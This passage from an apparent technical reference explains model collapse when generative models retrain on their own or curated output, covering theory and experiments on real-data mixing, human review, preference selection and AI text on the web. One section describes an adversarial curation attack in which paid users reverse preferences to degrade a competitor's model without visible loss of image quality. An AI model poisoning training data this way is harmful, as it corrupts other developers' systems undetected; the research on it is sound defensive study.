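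This loop approaches the truth, but it may take a long time. When data accumulate without new real data, the error levels off instead. If $\alpha$ is the smaller of the two exponents, halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds when a quarter of each batch is real, and about 1,000 times as many when a tenth is. These figures describe an upper bound, but the actual rates were broadly similar in simulations with simple models.

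Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model of 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. Without real data, its output lost nearly all its variety and its predictions got steadily worse. With 10% real data, its output stayed varied and its predictions kept improving. This is encouraging, but 50 rounds of fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles is very different from training a frontier model. The theorem also does not strictly cover the experiment, because the likelihood objective used to train language models does not directly meet its assumptions. Fu et al. (2025) show in *A Theoretical Perspective* that a constant share of real data also ensures convergence when transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, learn from examples in a prompt.

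A much smaller amount of real data can prevent total collapse. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) analysed exponential families, which are simple models such as the bell curve and the coin toss. If such a model trains only on its own output by maximum likelihood, it ends up producing almost no variety. Adding a single outside data point in every round can be enough to stop this, even if the number of synthetic points is practically infinite. One of their simulations used a model equivalent to ten coins with the same bias. Without outside data, the coins would end up always landing heads or always landing tails. When the researchers added one real observation per round, with two coins one way up and eight the other, the model did not collapse in ten million rounds.

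"Did not collapse" is a low bar, though. It means that the model's parameters go on fluctuating within a stable range, which may be wide. For a model that counts random events, such as customers per hour, the range is easy to work out from the formula in *Lost in Retraining*. If the true average is $\mu$ and each round includes $m$ real observations, the model's estimate wanders around $\mu$ with a variance of

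$$\frac{\mu}{2m}$$

An estimate made directly from $2m$ real observations would have the same variance. With one real observation per round, the model's estimate is therefore about as accurate as one made by watching the shop for two hours. If the true average is 4 customers, the estimate will typically be off by about 1.4, and generating more synthetic data does not reduce this error. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks, which have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes, operate in a very different regime.

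### Several models that learn from one another

Each loop so far has contained one model, but on the web a model also trains on text from its competitors. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* represents this as a network of arrows, each pointing from a source of data to a model that learns from it. The paper defines collapse as an error much larger than the model would have with the same amount of natural data.

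Whether a model collapses depends on which models and data sources feed into its training. Suppose model A trains only on its own output, and model B trains on A's output together with a stable source of real data. A drifts because it has no real data to correct it. B collapses too, because it keeps training on A's growing error. Including some good data is therefore not enough if other training data come from a model cut off from any stable source.

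However, a stable source need not be human. The paper counts any source that never changes, including a model that was trained once on real data and then frozen. Such a model passes on its own gaps and mistakes indefinitely, but they don't grow, which is enough for stability.

Learning from other developers' models can also help. Vu and colleagues considered developers who share public data but also hold private data. Text published from one developer's model carries some of what that developer's private data contained, so other models can learn concepts they would otherwise have missed. In the experiments, however, the models' performance on shared tasks also became more alike. Testing one model at a time would reveal the gain in knowledge but not the growing similarity.

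### When the data labelled real are wrong

All the guarantees that rely on real data assume that those data come from the distribution the model is supposed to learn. Wang and colleagues showed that when the supposedly real data come from a fixed, biased source instead, the loop still converges just as fast, but to the bias.

In the earlier billing program example, suppose that maintainers approve code with the wrong renewal date in a fifth of leap-day cases, and that a developer counts approved code as real data. More rounds of training on such data make the model better at reproducing what maintainers approve, so its error rate on leap-day cases approaches a fifth. A check against held-out approved code would show steady improvement. Wang and colleagues also note that people and models now draft and edit much published work together over several rounds, and their framework does not cover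 data that are neither purely real nor purely synthetic.

The bias can be temporary. If it shrinks in proportion to $t^{-q}$ as people correct the data, the loop does approach the truth, with the error bounded by the order of

$$t^{-\min(r,\,q,\,\alpha)}$$

again apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The slowest of the three processes sets the pace: the model's own learning, the correction of the data, or the supply of new real data. A better learning algorithm can raise $r$, but it does nothing for $q$, which depends on how quickly the people who collect and check the data find the errors in them.

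## Human review as a filter on training data

When a reviewer accepts some of a model's output and discards the rest, the next model learns from a changed distribution. Let $p(x)$ be the share of item $x$ in the output, and $a(x)$ the chance that the reviewer accepts it. If the next model reproduces the accepted data perfectly, item $x$ has the following share in its output:

$$p_{\text{next}}(x)=\frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{\sum_z p(z)\,a(z)}$$

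The denominator is the share of all output that the reviewer accepts, and it only makes the new shares add up to 1. If the reviewer is twice as likely to accept one item as another, the first item's share doubles relative to the second's in every generation.

Review adds information only when reviewers accept right and wrong items at different rates. A reviewer who accepts 90% of items regardless of quality just makes the dataset smaller. Review also can't restore anything the model has stopped producing. If no program in a batch handles the Ethiopian calendar, reviewers can't approve one, so somebody has to write one.

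Review can speed up the loss of rare content. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of correct code in a familiar style but only 60% of correct code in an unusual style, because the unusual style looks suspicious. The unusual code then loses a third of its share relative to the familiar code in every generation. After ten generations, that relative share is less than 2% of what it was, even if the reviewer never approves incorrect code.

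### A simple model of review and forgetting

The following model is an illustration made for this reference and does not come from the literature. Divide all output into correct and wrong items, and let $q$ be the correct share of a model's fresh output. The reviewer accepts a correct item with chance $a$ and a wrong one with chance $b$, the false acceptance rate. After review, the correct share is

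$$q'=\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}$$

Review multiplies the odds that an item is correct by $a/b$. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$, the odds triple, so a batch that was half correct becomes 75% correct.

The next model learns from the accepted batch but loses some of the correct behaviour in it, for example because the sample is finite or the training is imprecise. Let $m$ be the share lost, so that a fraction $(1-m)q'$ of the next model's fresh output is correct. With $m=0.1$, the 75% falls to 67.5%. The following generations produce 77.6%, 82.1% and 83.9% correct output, and the gains keep shrinking.

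The process stops moving when review puts back exactly what retraining removes. Setting the next $q$ equal to the current one and solving gives the steady state

$$q^*=\frac{(1-m)a-b}{a-b}=1-\frac{m}{1-b/a}$$

as long as $b$ is below $(1-m)a$. With these numbers it is 85%. If $b$ is at or above $(1-m)a$, here 0.81, the correct share dwindles to zero. A reviewer who accepts 90% of correct items and 85% of wrong ones still favours the truth, but too weakly to keep up with the losses.

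The table shows the steady state for several false acceptance rates, with $a=0.9$ and $m=0.1$.

| False acceptance rate $b$ | Correct share of fresh output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.7 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.81 or more | 0% |

Even a reviewer who never accepts a wrong item leaves 10% of fresh output wrong, because the loss comes after the review. Raising $b$ from 0 to 0.3 lowers steady-state accuracy by only 5 percentage points, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers it by 45. Steady-state accuracy depends only on the ratio $b/a$, so being stricter doesn't change it if the ratio stays the same. A reviewer who accepts 30% of correct items and 10% of wrong ones ends at 85% accuracy, the same as the more lenient reviewer with $b = 0.3$, but keeps only 27% of the output instead of 81%.

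The model holds $a$, $b$ and $m$ constant, so it doesn't cover a reviewer whose $b$ rises over time. It also assumes that each generation's data replace the previous generation's and that all errors are equally easy to catch.

### How accurate a reviewer has to be

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar boundary in reinforcement learning when an unreliable checker marks each answer right or wrong and the marks serve as rewards. The outcome depends on the sign of $J=a-b$. If $J$ is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%. If it is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if it is negative, accuracy falls to zero. The paper's equation has no term for forgetting. The simple model above has the same boundary, $b=a$, when it also leaves out forgetting ($m=0$).

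Experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which deliberately falsified test results, show that a model's performance can decline gradually as its checker makes more errors. When the checker wrongly failed 5% of good answers and wrongly passed 5% of bad ones, the model's reward on unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) peaked at 0.892. The peak was 0.869 with both error rates at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, which makes the verdict random. Small differences between settings mean little, because nearly all the runs used a single random seed and recording the peak favours chance highs.

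Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how many errors a reviewer can cope with in a single round. A model labels examples as belonging to one of two classes, a reviewer discards some of them, and a new model learns from the rest. With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels before review is below

$$p_*=\frac{1}{1+b/a}$$

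and learns the exact opposite of the truth if the share is above it. Without review, $a=b$ and the threshold is 50%. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$ it is 75%. The condition amounts to correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among those that the reviewer accepts. The new model follows the majority, and with unlimited data a bare majority is enough.

This is much more optimistic than the steady state of 85%, because it assumes that wrong labels are scattered at random and cancel out. The simple model assumes that a new model reproduces errors in proportion to their share of the data. Which assumption fits a language model better probably depends on the error. Occasional wrong digits may average out, but a misconception repeated in the same form a thousand times won't.

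Feng and colleagues tested the theory on a task with computable answers: finding the eigenvalues of small matrices, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. A model trained on 200,000 examples got 20.2% of its answers right to within 1%. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, the best one was right 60.4% of the time, so a good reviewer had many correct answers to find.

In the main experiment, the researchers simulated reviewers who accepted every correct answer and a fixed share of wrong ones, then trained new models on up to 10 million accepted answers. With no review, the new model did worse than its predecessor even with 50 times as much data. With perfect review, its accuracy nearly doubled. It began to beat its predecessor at a threshold value of about 0.65, meaning the reviewer passed a little over half of all wrong answers. The theory, applied literally to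 a model that gets four fifths of its answers wrong, would require a reviewer who passes at most a quarter of the wrong ones. The result therefore matches the theory only roughly, but reviewers could pass more wrong answers than the theory allows.

In a simulation with a weak reviewer, training on about 10,000 accepted examples gave a better result than training on more, because beyond that point the model mainly learns the reviewer's mistakes more precisely.

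The other experiment used news summaries. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries. They then had the model summarise all the articles and kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. A model trained on this selection did better than one trained on all the professional summaries. However, they chose the summaries by comparing each one with the professional summary of the same article, as a reviewer with an answer key would. The selection therefore added human information that the first model had not seen in training.

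Without the answer key, selection quality was harder to predict. Llama-3 writes better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as good as random ones. Being good at a task therefore doesn't guarantee a large gap between $a$ and $b$ when reviewing output from another source. That gap also depends on how much the reviewer's errors overlap with those of the model under review, so a reviewer should be tested on that model's output.

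### Errors that review does not catch

An average false acceptance rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that in the simple model, again with $a=0.9$ and $m=0.1$, half of the correct behaviour lost in each retraining becomes obvious errors and half becomes hidden ones. The reviewer accepts 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the hidden ones. On an even mix, the average is 50%, for which the table gives a steady state of 78%.

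The process never reaches that steady state. Review cannot lower the ratio of hidden errors to correct output, because the reviewer accepts both at the same rate, and each retraining adds more hidden errors. If the first model's output is entirely correct, about 50% of output is still correct after ten generations and about 21% after twenty. Almost all the errors by then are hidden. The leap-day error in the billing program is hidden from a maintainer who checks only that the program no longer crashes.

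*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on unreliable checkers in reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion from experiments. The harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. Random errors mostly delay learning, while wrong answers that reliably pass can cause it to stall or collapse. The survey rates this evidence as strong in a narrow set of settings and thin elsewhere. According to the survey, a checker's accuracy on a fixed test set is only a rough predictor of its effect on training, because its error rate can change as the model's output changes.

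### Where repeated review leads

A reviewer's mistakes are usually biased in some direction, and repeated review can pass that bias on to the model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, using the same linear regression as earlier, with $d$ features $x$, true weights $w^*$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$.

They represent the reviewer's knowledge as a ball, meaning all the settings of the weights within a distance $r$ of a centre $w_c$. The true weights lie somewhere in the ball, though not necessarily at the centre. The reviewer accepts an example if

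$$|y-x^\top w_c|\le r\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c$$

where $\sigma_c$ is an allowance for noise. The value of $y$ may thus differ from what the reviewer expects, but only up to a limit. The distance from $w_c$ to $w^*$ is the reviewer's bias, and a smaller $r$ means a more selective reviewer. Reviewers never have to state $w_c$ or $r$, and may not know them. They only answer yes or no.

The first model learns from real data. In every later round, the current model generates examples, the reviewer filters them, and the next model learns only from the examples accepted in that round.

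In a simplified version, each model estimates a single number, the average adult height in a population. The true average is 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The first model, trained on the heights of only a handful of people, estimates 164 cm. The reviewer thinks 175 cm is typical and accepts any height from 165 to 185 cm. Each model generates a practically unlimited number of heights with the same 10 cm standard deviation, and the next model's estimate is the average of those the reviewer accepts. The estimates are as follows.

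| Generation | Estimated average | Error |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 164.0 cm | 6.0 cm |
| After one review | 172.0 cm | 2.0 cm |
| After two | 174.1 cm | 4.1 cm |
| After three | 174.7 cm | 4.7 cm |
| In the long run | 175.0 cm | 5.0 cm |

The first review removes most of the low values and brings the estimate much closer to the truth. Later reviews move it past the truth to the reviewer's own idea of the average. A developer who stopped after one round would see only the improvement. The first review helps because the first model was inaccurate. If that model had started at exactly 170 cm, the true average, the same review would have moved it to 173.6 cm.

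Yi and colleagues describe this filtering as trading variance for bias. The first model's estimate varies with the small real sample it was trained on, and filtering reduces that variation. If an unbiased reviewer accepts values within one standard deviation of the centre, one round cuts the variance inherited from the real data to about 8% of its original size. A biased reviewer adds a systematic error that more synthetic data cannot remove. One round of review therefore helps when it removes more error from variance than it adds from bias, which is more likely when real data are scarce.

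In the long run, only the centre matters. Yi and colleagues proved that, for a suitable design of the synthetic inputs, the model's weights $\hat w_k$ after $k$ rounds satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat w_k-w_c\rVert^2\le\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat w_0-w_c\rVert^2+d\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\rho^{2(k-j)-1}}{n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of accepted examples for each feature direction in round $j$, and $\rho$ is a constant below 1. The first term is the remaining distance from the starting point to the reviewer's centre, which shrinks by a fixed factor every round. In the height example, $\rho$ is about 0.29. The second term is sampling noise, which disappears if the batches keep growing. The true weights $w^*$ do not appear anywhere in the formula. A more selective reviewer makes $\rho$ smaller, so the model reaches the same end point sooner.

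Without a reviewer there is no such pull, and growing batches can only limit how far the model drifts. A reviewer who filters only one side can be worse than none. Yi and colleagues also considered a reviewer who rejects values above some limit but never rejects low ones. The estimate is then certain to fall eventually below any given level, because each round removes high values and nothing offsets their loss.

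#### The three experiments

The regression experiments used a model with eight weights. In a single round with 100 real and 800 synthetic examples, retraining improved the original estimate when the reviewer's bias was small and worsened it when the bias was large, much as the formula had predicted. Yi and colleagues then ran 60 rounds and increased the batch from 100 to 5,500 examples. The model converged to the reviewer's centre when that centre was a distance of 1 from the truth. When the reviewer was unbiased, the model did better throughout than one trained on unfiltered output.

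The experiment with images used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The first image generator was trained on only 500 real digits. The reviewer was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. The strongest version of the reviewer learned from 60,000 real examples. In each of 40 rounds, the next generator was trained on the 10% of images of each digit that the reviewer rated most realistic.

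Yi and colleagues measured the results by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The best filtered model reached an FID of 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real digits. The images degenerated without review, and the improvement stopped early or reversed when reviewers were trained on fewer real digits. The strongest reviewer had been trained on 120 times as many real digits as the first generator, so the improvement is best understood as a transfer of what the reviewer had learned from them.

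A second measure, based on the probability the model assigns to real test images, showed the predicted reversal. In runs of 50 rounds, the score (lower is again better) improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, ending at about 111. The generator trained on all the real digits scored 92.12. Larger synthetic batches sped up the early gains but led to about the same final score. Yi and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the reviewer too often rejecting the kinds of digit that are harder to draw. Meanwhile the digits kept getting sharper, so anyone judging by appearance would have seen only improvement. When the first generator was trained on all 60,000 digits, review still prevented collapse but no longer improved the FID.

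For language, they fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M on an eighth of a collection of news articles and summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the current model summarised the training articles, and the next model learned from the eighth of the summaries that overlapped most with the human-written ones. Scores rose at first and then levelled off, while without filtering they stayed around the starting value. This supports the claim about early gains. But the reviewer could compare each summary with a human-written one, as in Feng and colleagues' summary experiment, so the result does not test whether a language model converges to a mistaken reviewer's beliefs.

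That remains an extrapolation from regression and small images. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a single true setting of the weights, and that natural language may not have one. The pull would plausibly go in the same direction for language models, since it comes from repeatedly filtering the same way, but how many generations it would take is unknown.

### Selection by preference

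Reviewers often choose the output they like best, without judging whether it is right. The image generator Midjourney produces four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The JourneyDB data set collects the enlarged pictures, and other models can train on it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when, over many generations, each model trains on outputs that people picked from the one before.

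In their model, each item has a score $r(x)$, and a user who sees $K$ items picks one with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. With two items this is the formula that reward models use. If $K$ is very large and each model learns only from the picks, the distribution after $t$ rounds is

$$p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

A mild majority preference is enough to nearly eliminate an equally good alternative. Suppose two answers to a question are both correct and equally common, but people prefer the first by two to one. The odds in favour of the first double every generation, so after ten generations the second makes up about 0.1% of the output.

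Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the current variance of $e^{r(x)}$, until the average reaches its maximum and the variance is zero. Preference selection therefore improves average quality by removing variation in quality. Differences among the top-scoring items survive, because the limit is the first model's distribution restricted to those items.

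The formula also connects this process to RLHF, which usually includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. With many candidates per choice, $t$ rounds of selection and retraining have the same effect as RLHF with $\beta=1/t$. Users who simply pick pictures they like are therefore training future models towards their preferences, with a penalty that gets weaker every generation.

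Ferbach and colleagues tested this on the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10. When they scored pictures by the probability that they showed an aeroplane, the model drew almost only aeroplanes after ten rounds of retraining. They then scored pictures by how confident a classifier was about their class. This score was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the classes' shares of the output became more and more unequal. When two thirds of each training set were real photographs, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose before levelling off.

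According to the theory, real data limit the drift if selected output makes up less than $1/K$ of the training mix, where $K$ is the number of items users choose among. The model then stays within a fixed distance of the real distribution. If users choose among four pictures, selected output must be less than a quarter of the mix. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the drift may also stay limited when the share is larger.

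### Reviewers who disagree

Whether differences in people's tastes preserve variety depends on how those tastes differ and how a developer combines their choices. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds random differences in taste to the model of Ferbach and colleagues. These differences vary independently from candidate to candidate, so they average out to a single score per item, and purely synthetic training still converges to the items with the highest score.

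The end point is also fragile. If two kinds of item have nearly equal averages, a slight shift in taste can change which one takes over. Zhao and colleagues proved that mixing in data from a fixed reference source removes this fragility if the reference share is above $1-1/K$. For four candidates that is three quarters, the same boundary as before. Above that share, the model converges to a single end point that small changes in taste move only slightly.

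Lasting groups with different tastes have another effect. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a share $\phi$ of users who choose by a different score $\tilde r(x)$. With many candidates per choice, the update is

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}\,e^{r}}+\phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}\,e^{\tilde r}}\right]$$

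where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the current output. They had hostile users in mind, but the formula applies just as well to a minority with different tastes. When that minority's favourites become rare, $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\tilde r}$ falls, and the minority picks the few that are left more and more eagerly. Suppose that 60% of users prefer A to B by two to one, and 40% prefer B to A by two to one. The model settles at 80% A and 20% B, whatever mix it starts from. But if the minority makes up 30% of users, B disappears. With preferences of this strength, a minority has to exceed a third to keep its favourite alive.

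Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) proved a general result of this kind in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. Under certain conditions, selection by several different scores leads to a stable distribution that keeps several competing kinds of highly rated output, even without real data. This distribution is what game theory calls a weighted Nash bargaining solution. It maximises the product of the parties' gains, each raised to a power that reflects the party's weight. The 80/20 split is an example, with the groups' sizes as weights.

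The result changes if every item has to satisfy both groups in turn. The two groups' multipliers are then multiplied together instead of averaged, and being rare no longer helps an item. *The Alignment Game* (2025) proves that, in the form of repeated selection it studies, no mechanism can simultaneously preserve variety where two curators disagree, give them equal influence, and reach an outcome that does not depend on the starting distribution.

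### Reviewers who want the model to fail

Wei and Zhang were mainly concerned about a company paying people to make bad choices on a competitor's platform, knowing that the competitor will train on those choices. Whether this works depends on the covariance between $e^{r}$ and $e^{\tilde r}$, which measures whether the hostile users tend to pick things that real users like or dislike. If the covariance is positive, the model still moves towards what real users want, but if it is negative, this is no longer guaranteed and the average score can fall.

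They simulated the attack on CIFAR-10, with users who preferred some classes of picture to others. When the attackers reversed a random 20% of the recorded preferences, the model still produced a reasonable share of the preferred classes, although results varied a lot between runs. When the attackers instead reversed the 20% that would do the most damage, and adapted their choice as the model changed, the model came to produce mostly the classes that users liked least. The quality of the pictures did not noticeably decline, so inspecting them one at a time would not have revealed the attack.

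Adding real photographs moved the mix of classes back towards that of the real data but not towards what users preferred. Removing unusual choices is also risky, because a genuine minority's choices can look much like an attack. The formula doesn't include intent, so honest reviewers whose approvals consistently favour the wrong items would push a model in the same direction as paid saboteurs.

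## How model output returns as human data

In most of the loops described so far, the developer knows which data came from a model. But a lot of model output enters training sets as human data. A chatbot writes a web page, a paid worker pastes in a chatbot's answer, or an annotator leaves a suggested label unchanged, and a developer later collects the result without knowing that a model produced it. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, call this data feedback. Records of people's interactions with one model end up on the internet, and a later model trains on them as if they were human observations.

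Taori and Hashimoto's main example is a program that suggests tags for photos. Some users tag their photos by hand, while others accept the suggested tags and post them. When the developer collects tagged photos to train the next version, it can't tell which tags people wrote themselves. If the program tends to tag female doctors as nurses, that mistake enters the training set as if people had chosen the tag. This worry predates chatbots. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers began watermarking the output of their translation system because they feared it would train on its own translations.

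### When bias grows and when it stays bounded

Suppose a set of photos shows female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A model that always gives the most probable label adds only "nurse" labels to the pool. It is right two thirds of the time, which is the best possible accuracy on these photos. A model that picks labels at random, with the same frequencies as its training data, keeps the pool at two thirds nurses but is right only five ninths of the time.

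Taori and Hashimoto turned this into a general result. In every round, people label $m$ new items, the latest model labels $k$ more, and the next model trains on the whole pool. Let $\delta$ be the most by which the bias of a model's labels can differ from the bias of its training data, where bias is any measured share, such as the share of nurses. A training method with a small $\delta$ is what they call consistently calibrated. If $\delta$ does not grow as the pool grows, the model's bias never differs from that of the human labels by more than

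$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however many rounds pass. The limit follows from a simple balance. Let $B$ be the pool's excess bias. The model's labels then have an excess of at most $B+\delta$, and they make up a share $k/(m+k)$ of each new batch. The pool stops changing when a new batch is exactly as biased as the pool itself:

$$B=\frac{k}{m+k}\,(B+\delta)\quad\Rightarrow\quad B=\frac{k}{m}\,\delta$$

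Adding the model's own $\delta$ to this gives the bound. With a $\delta$ of 2 percentage points, the bias can grow to 4 points if people supply half of the new labels and to 10 points if they supply a fifth. If they supply only one label in a hundred, the bound is 200 points, which is too large to limit the bias.

Three experiments show how much $\delta$ matters. In the first, a classifier learned from small pictures, half of them of dogs. It reproduced the frequencies in its training data well. After 90 rounds in which it supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy improved over the same period because the training set had grown tenfold, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the growing bias.

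In the second, the model labelled people in photographs of activities such as cooking. In the categories examined, about 70% of the people in the data were labelled female, but the first model predicted that label 90% of the time. This gives a $\delta$ of 20 points, so the bound exceeds 100% even if people supply half of the new labels. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 95% of the time when people supplied half of the new labels, and 97% when they supplied a fifth. In categories with mostly men, the bias grew towards men, so an average over all categories could have hidden both changes.

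The third experiment used GPT-2 to complete sentences and counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive text. When the model drew its words at random from the more probable ones, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the predicted limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated $\delta$ from the first model alone, which can make the estimate too small. They then trained the model for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its training data and matched the frequencies in it more closely. The beam-search average fell to 0.8, but perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599. This supports their explanation, though few developers would accept such an increase in perplexity.

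$\delta$ is probably not small for today's chatbots, given how developers tune and sample them. The bound also assumes that people produced the $m$ human labels and that the distribution of those labels stays the same. These assumptions are safer for some data collection methods than for others.

### How much of the web models have written

In August 2026 the Pew Research Center in the United States published *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training data. They ran the pages through Open Pangram, a program that estimates from the wording whether a model wrote or substantially edited a text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English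 websites from the Internet Archive and used a commercial detector from the company that makes Open Pangram. The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covered 5.1 million pages in all languages. It combined Open Pangram with a second detector for pages containing English and corrected the results for both detectors' errors.

| Study | Pages | Share written or edited by AI |
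|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 32.8% |

The two 35% figures corroborate each other less than they seem to, because both rely on Pangram's detectors and they cover different periods. Pew Research Center also notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and that the dated pages are not a random subset.

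The figures of 10% and 32.8% are harder to reconcile. A detector flags some human pages and misses some AI pages. If $p$ is the true share of AI pages, $s$ the chance that the detector flags one, and $f$ the chance that it flags a human page, the flagged share is

$$g=s\,p+f\,(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{g-f}{s-f}$$

The Pew study flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably nearly all written by people. Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram flags about 73% of fully AI-generated English text. Correcting Pew's 10% for these two rates gives 12.5%. The corrected figure would reach 32.8% only if the detector caught as few as about 28% of AI pages.

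Part of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 40% of the archive's pages. Their detector settings also flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, compared with Pew's 1%, so they probably caught more lightly edited text. Neither study shows how much these differences matter, so a tenth to a third is a fair range for English pages.

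Correcting for detector errors matters even more outside English. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, although models had written almost none of them. To check that these flags were mistakes, Visokay and colleagues ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. For pages without English, Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text in a test set that used 2023-era models and covered a minority of the languages involved. The study's estimate of 17% for such pages is therefore much less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

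The upward trend is more certain than the exact share of AI text. The estimated AI share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. About four fifths of the increase came from pages on poorly linked sites, such as those of small businesses. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and about 6% on American government and university sites. A developer who favours well-linked sites would therefore collect a lower proportion of AI text than a random sample of the web contains.

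These figures combine pages that a model wrote entirely with pages that a person wrote and a model polished, though the polished pages may contain as many human facts as before. Dolezal and colleagues also compared content and found that sites they classified as AI-written or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the others, which fits the loss of rare content. They found no significant rise in factual errors as AI text became more common, but they compared only 33 monthly averages and could easily have missed a modest rise.

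### Annotators who ask a model

Labels and texts that developers pay people to produce may also come from models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and co-authors that 30% to 40% of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, used language models to produce text. The estimate dates from ChatGPT's first year. It concerns writing, where a model saves the most effort, and may not hold for tasks that take one click.

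Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that some of the others missed it. Respondents chose to take part, and "noticed" often meant that they had seen a suspicious style or an unusually fast answer. The survey therefore shows how common the problem is among research projects, but not what share of the answers came from models. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

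Most of the 44 had expected the problem. Those who took precautions mainly used warnings and attention checks, and about a third of them disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues cite earlier work in which such measures reduced model use but did not end it. When the researchers found suspect answers, 57% excluded them, but 14% included them without special treatment. For 38 of the 100 experienced researchers, one goal was to train machine-learning models.

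A common safeguard is to compare workers' answers with those of trusted coders. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) indicates why this may fail. In the study, 165 American crowd workers classified texts with copying and pasting disabled. Language models agreed with the original human coders about as well as those coders agreed among themselves, while the crowd workers agreed with the coders less. A worker who secretly submitted a model's labels would therefore probably have scored better on this check than one who did the work. The model's labels may even have been better for these tasks, but the developer would not have received the human second opinion they paid for.

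### Suggested labels that people correct

Some developers openly give annotators a model's label and ask them to correct it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States to check ten greenhouse gas figures, presented as an AI's extractions from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, with errors modelled on those that language models had made in the same task. Experts had established the right answers beforehand.

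All participants saw the same ten tables. The first three suggestions were all right for some participants and all wrong for others. The performance measures covered the remaining seven, of which four were wrong. How many errors survived depended mostly on their kind:

| Error in the suggestion | Caught | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| A typing error, such as two confused digits | 82% | 18% |
| A real value from the wrong cell of the table | about 77% | about 23% |
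| A value that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% | 69% |

Participants missed more than two thirds of the errors they had to apply the rules to catch, even though the rules were on the screen. If a model made these three kinds of error equally often, rule errors would be a third of all errors before review and nearly two thirds after it. The next model would then be trained on fewer errors, but most of them would be ones that people find hard to catch. These are the hidden errors that did the most damage in the simple model of review and forgetting.

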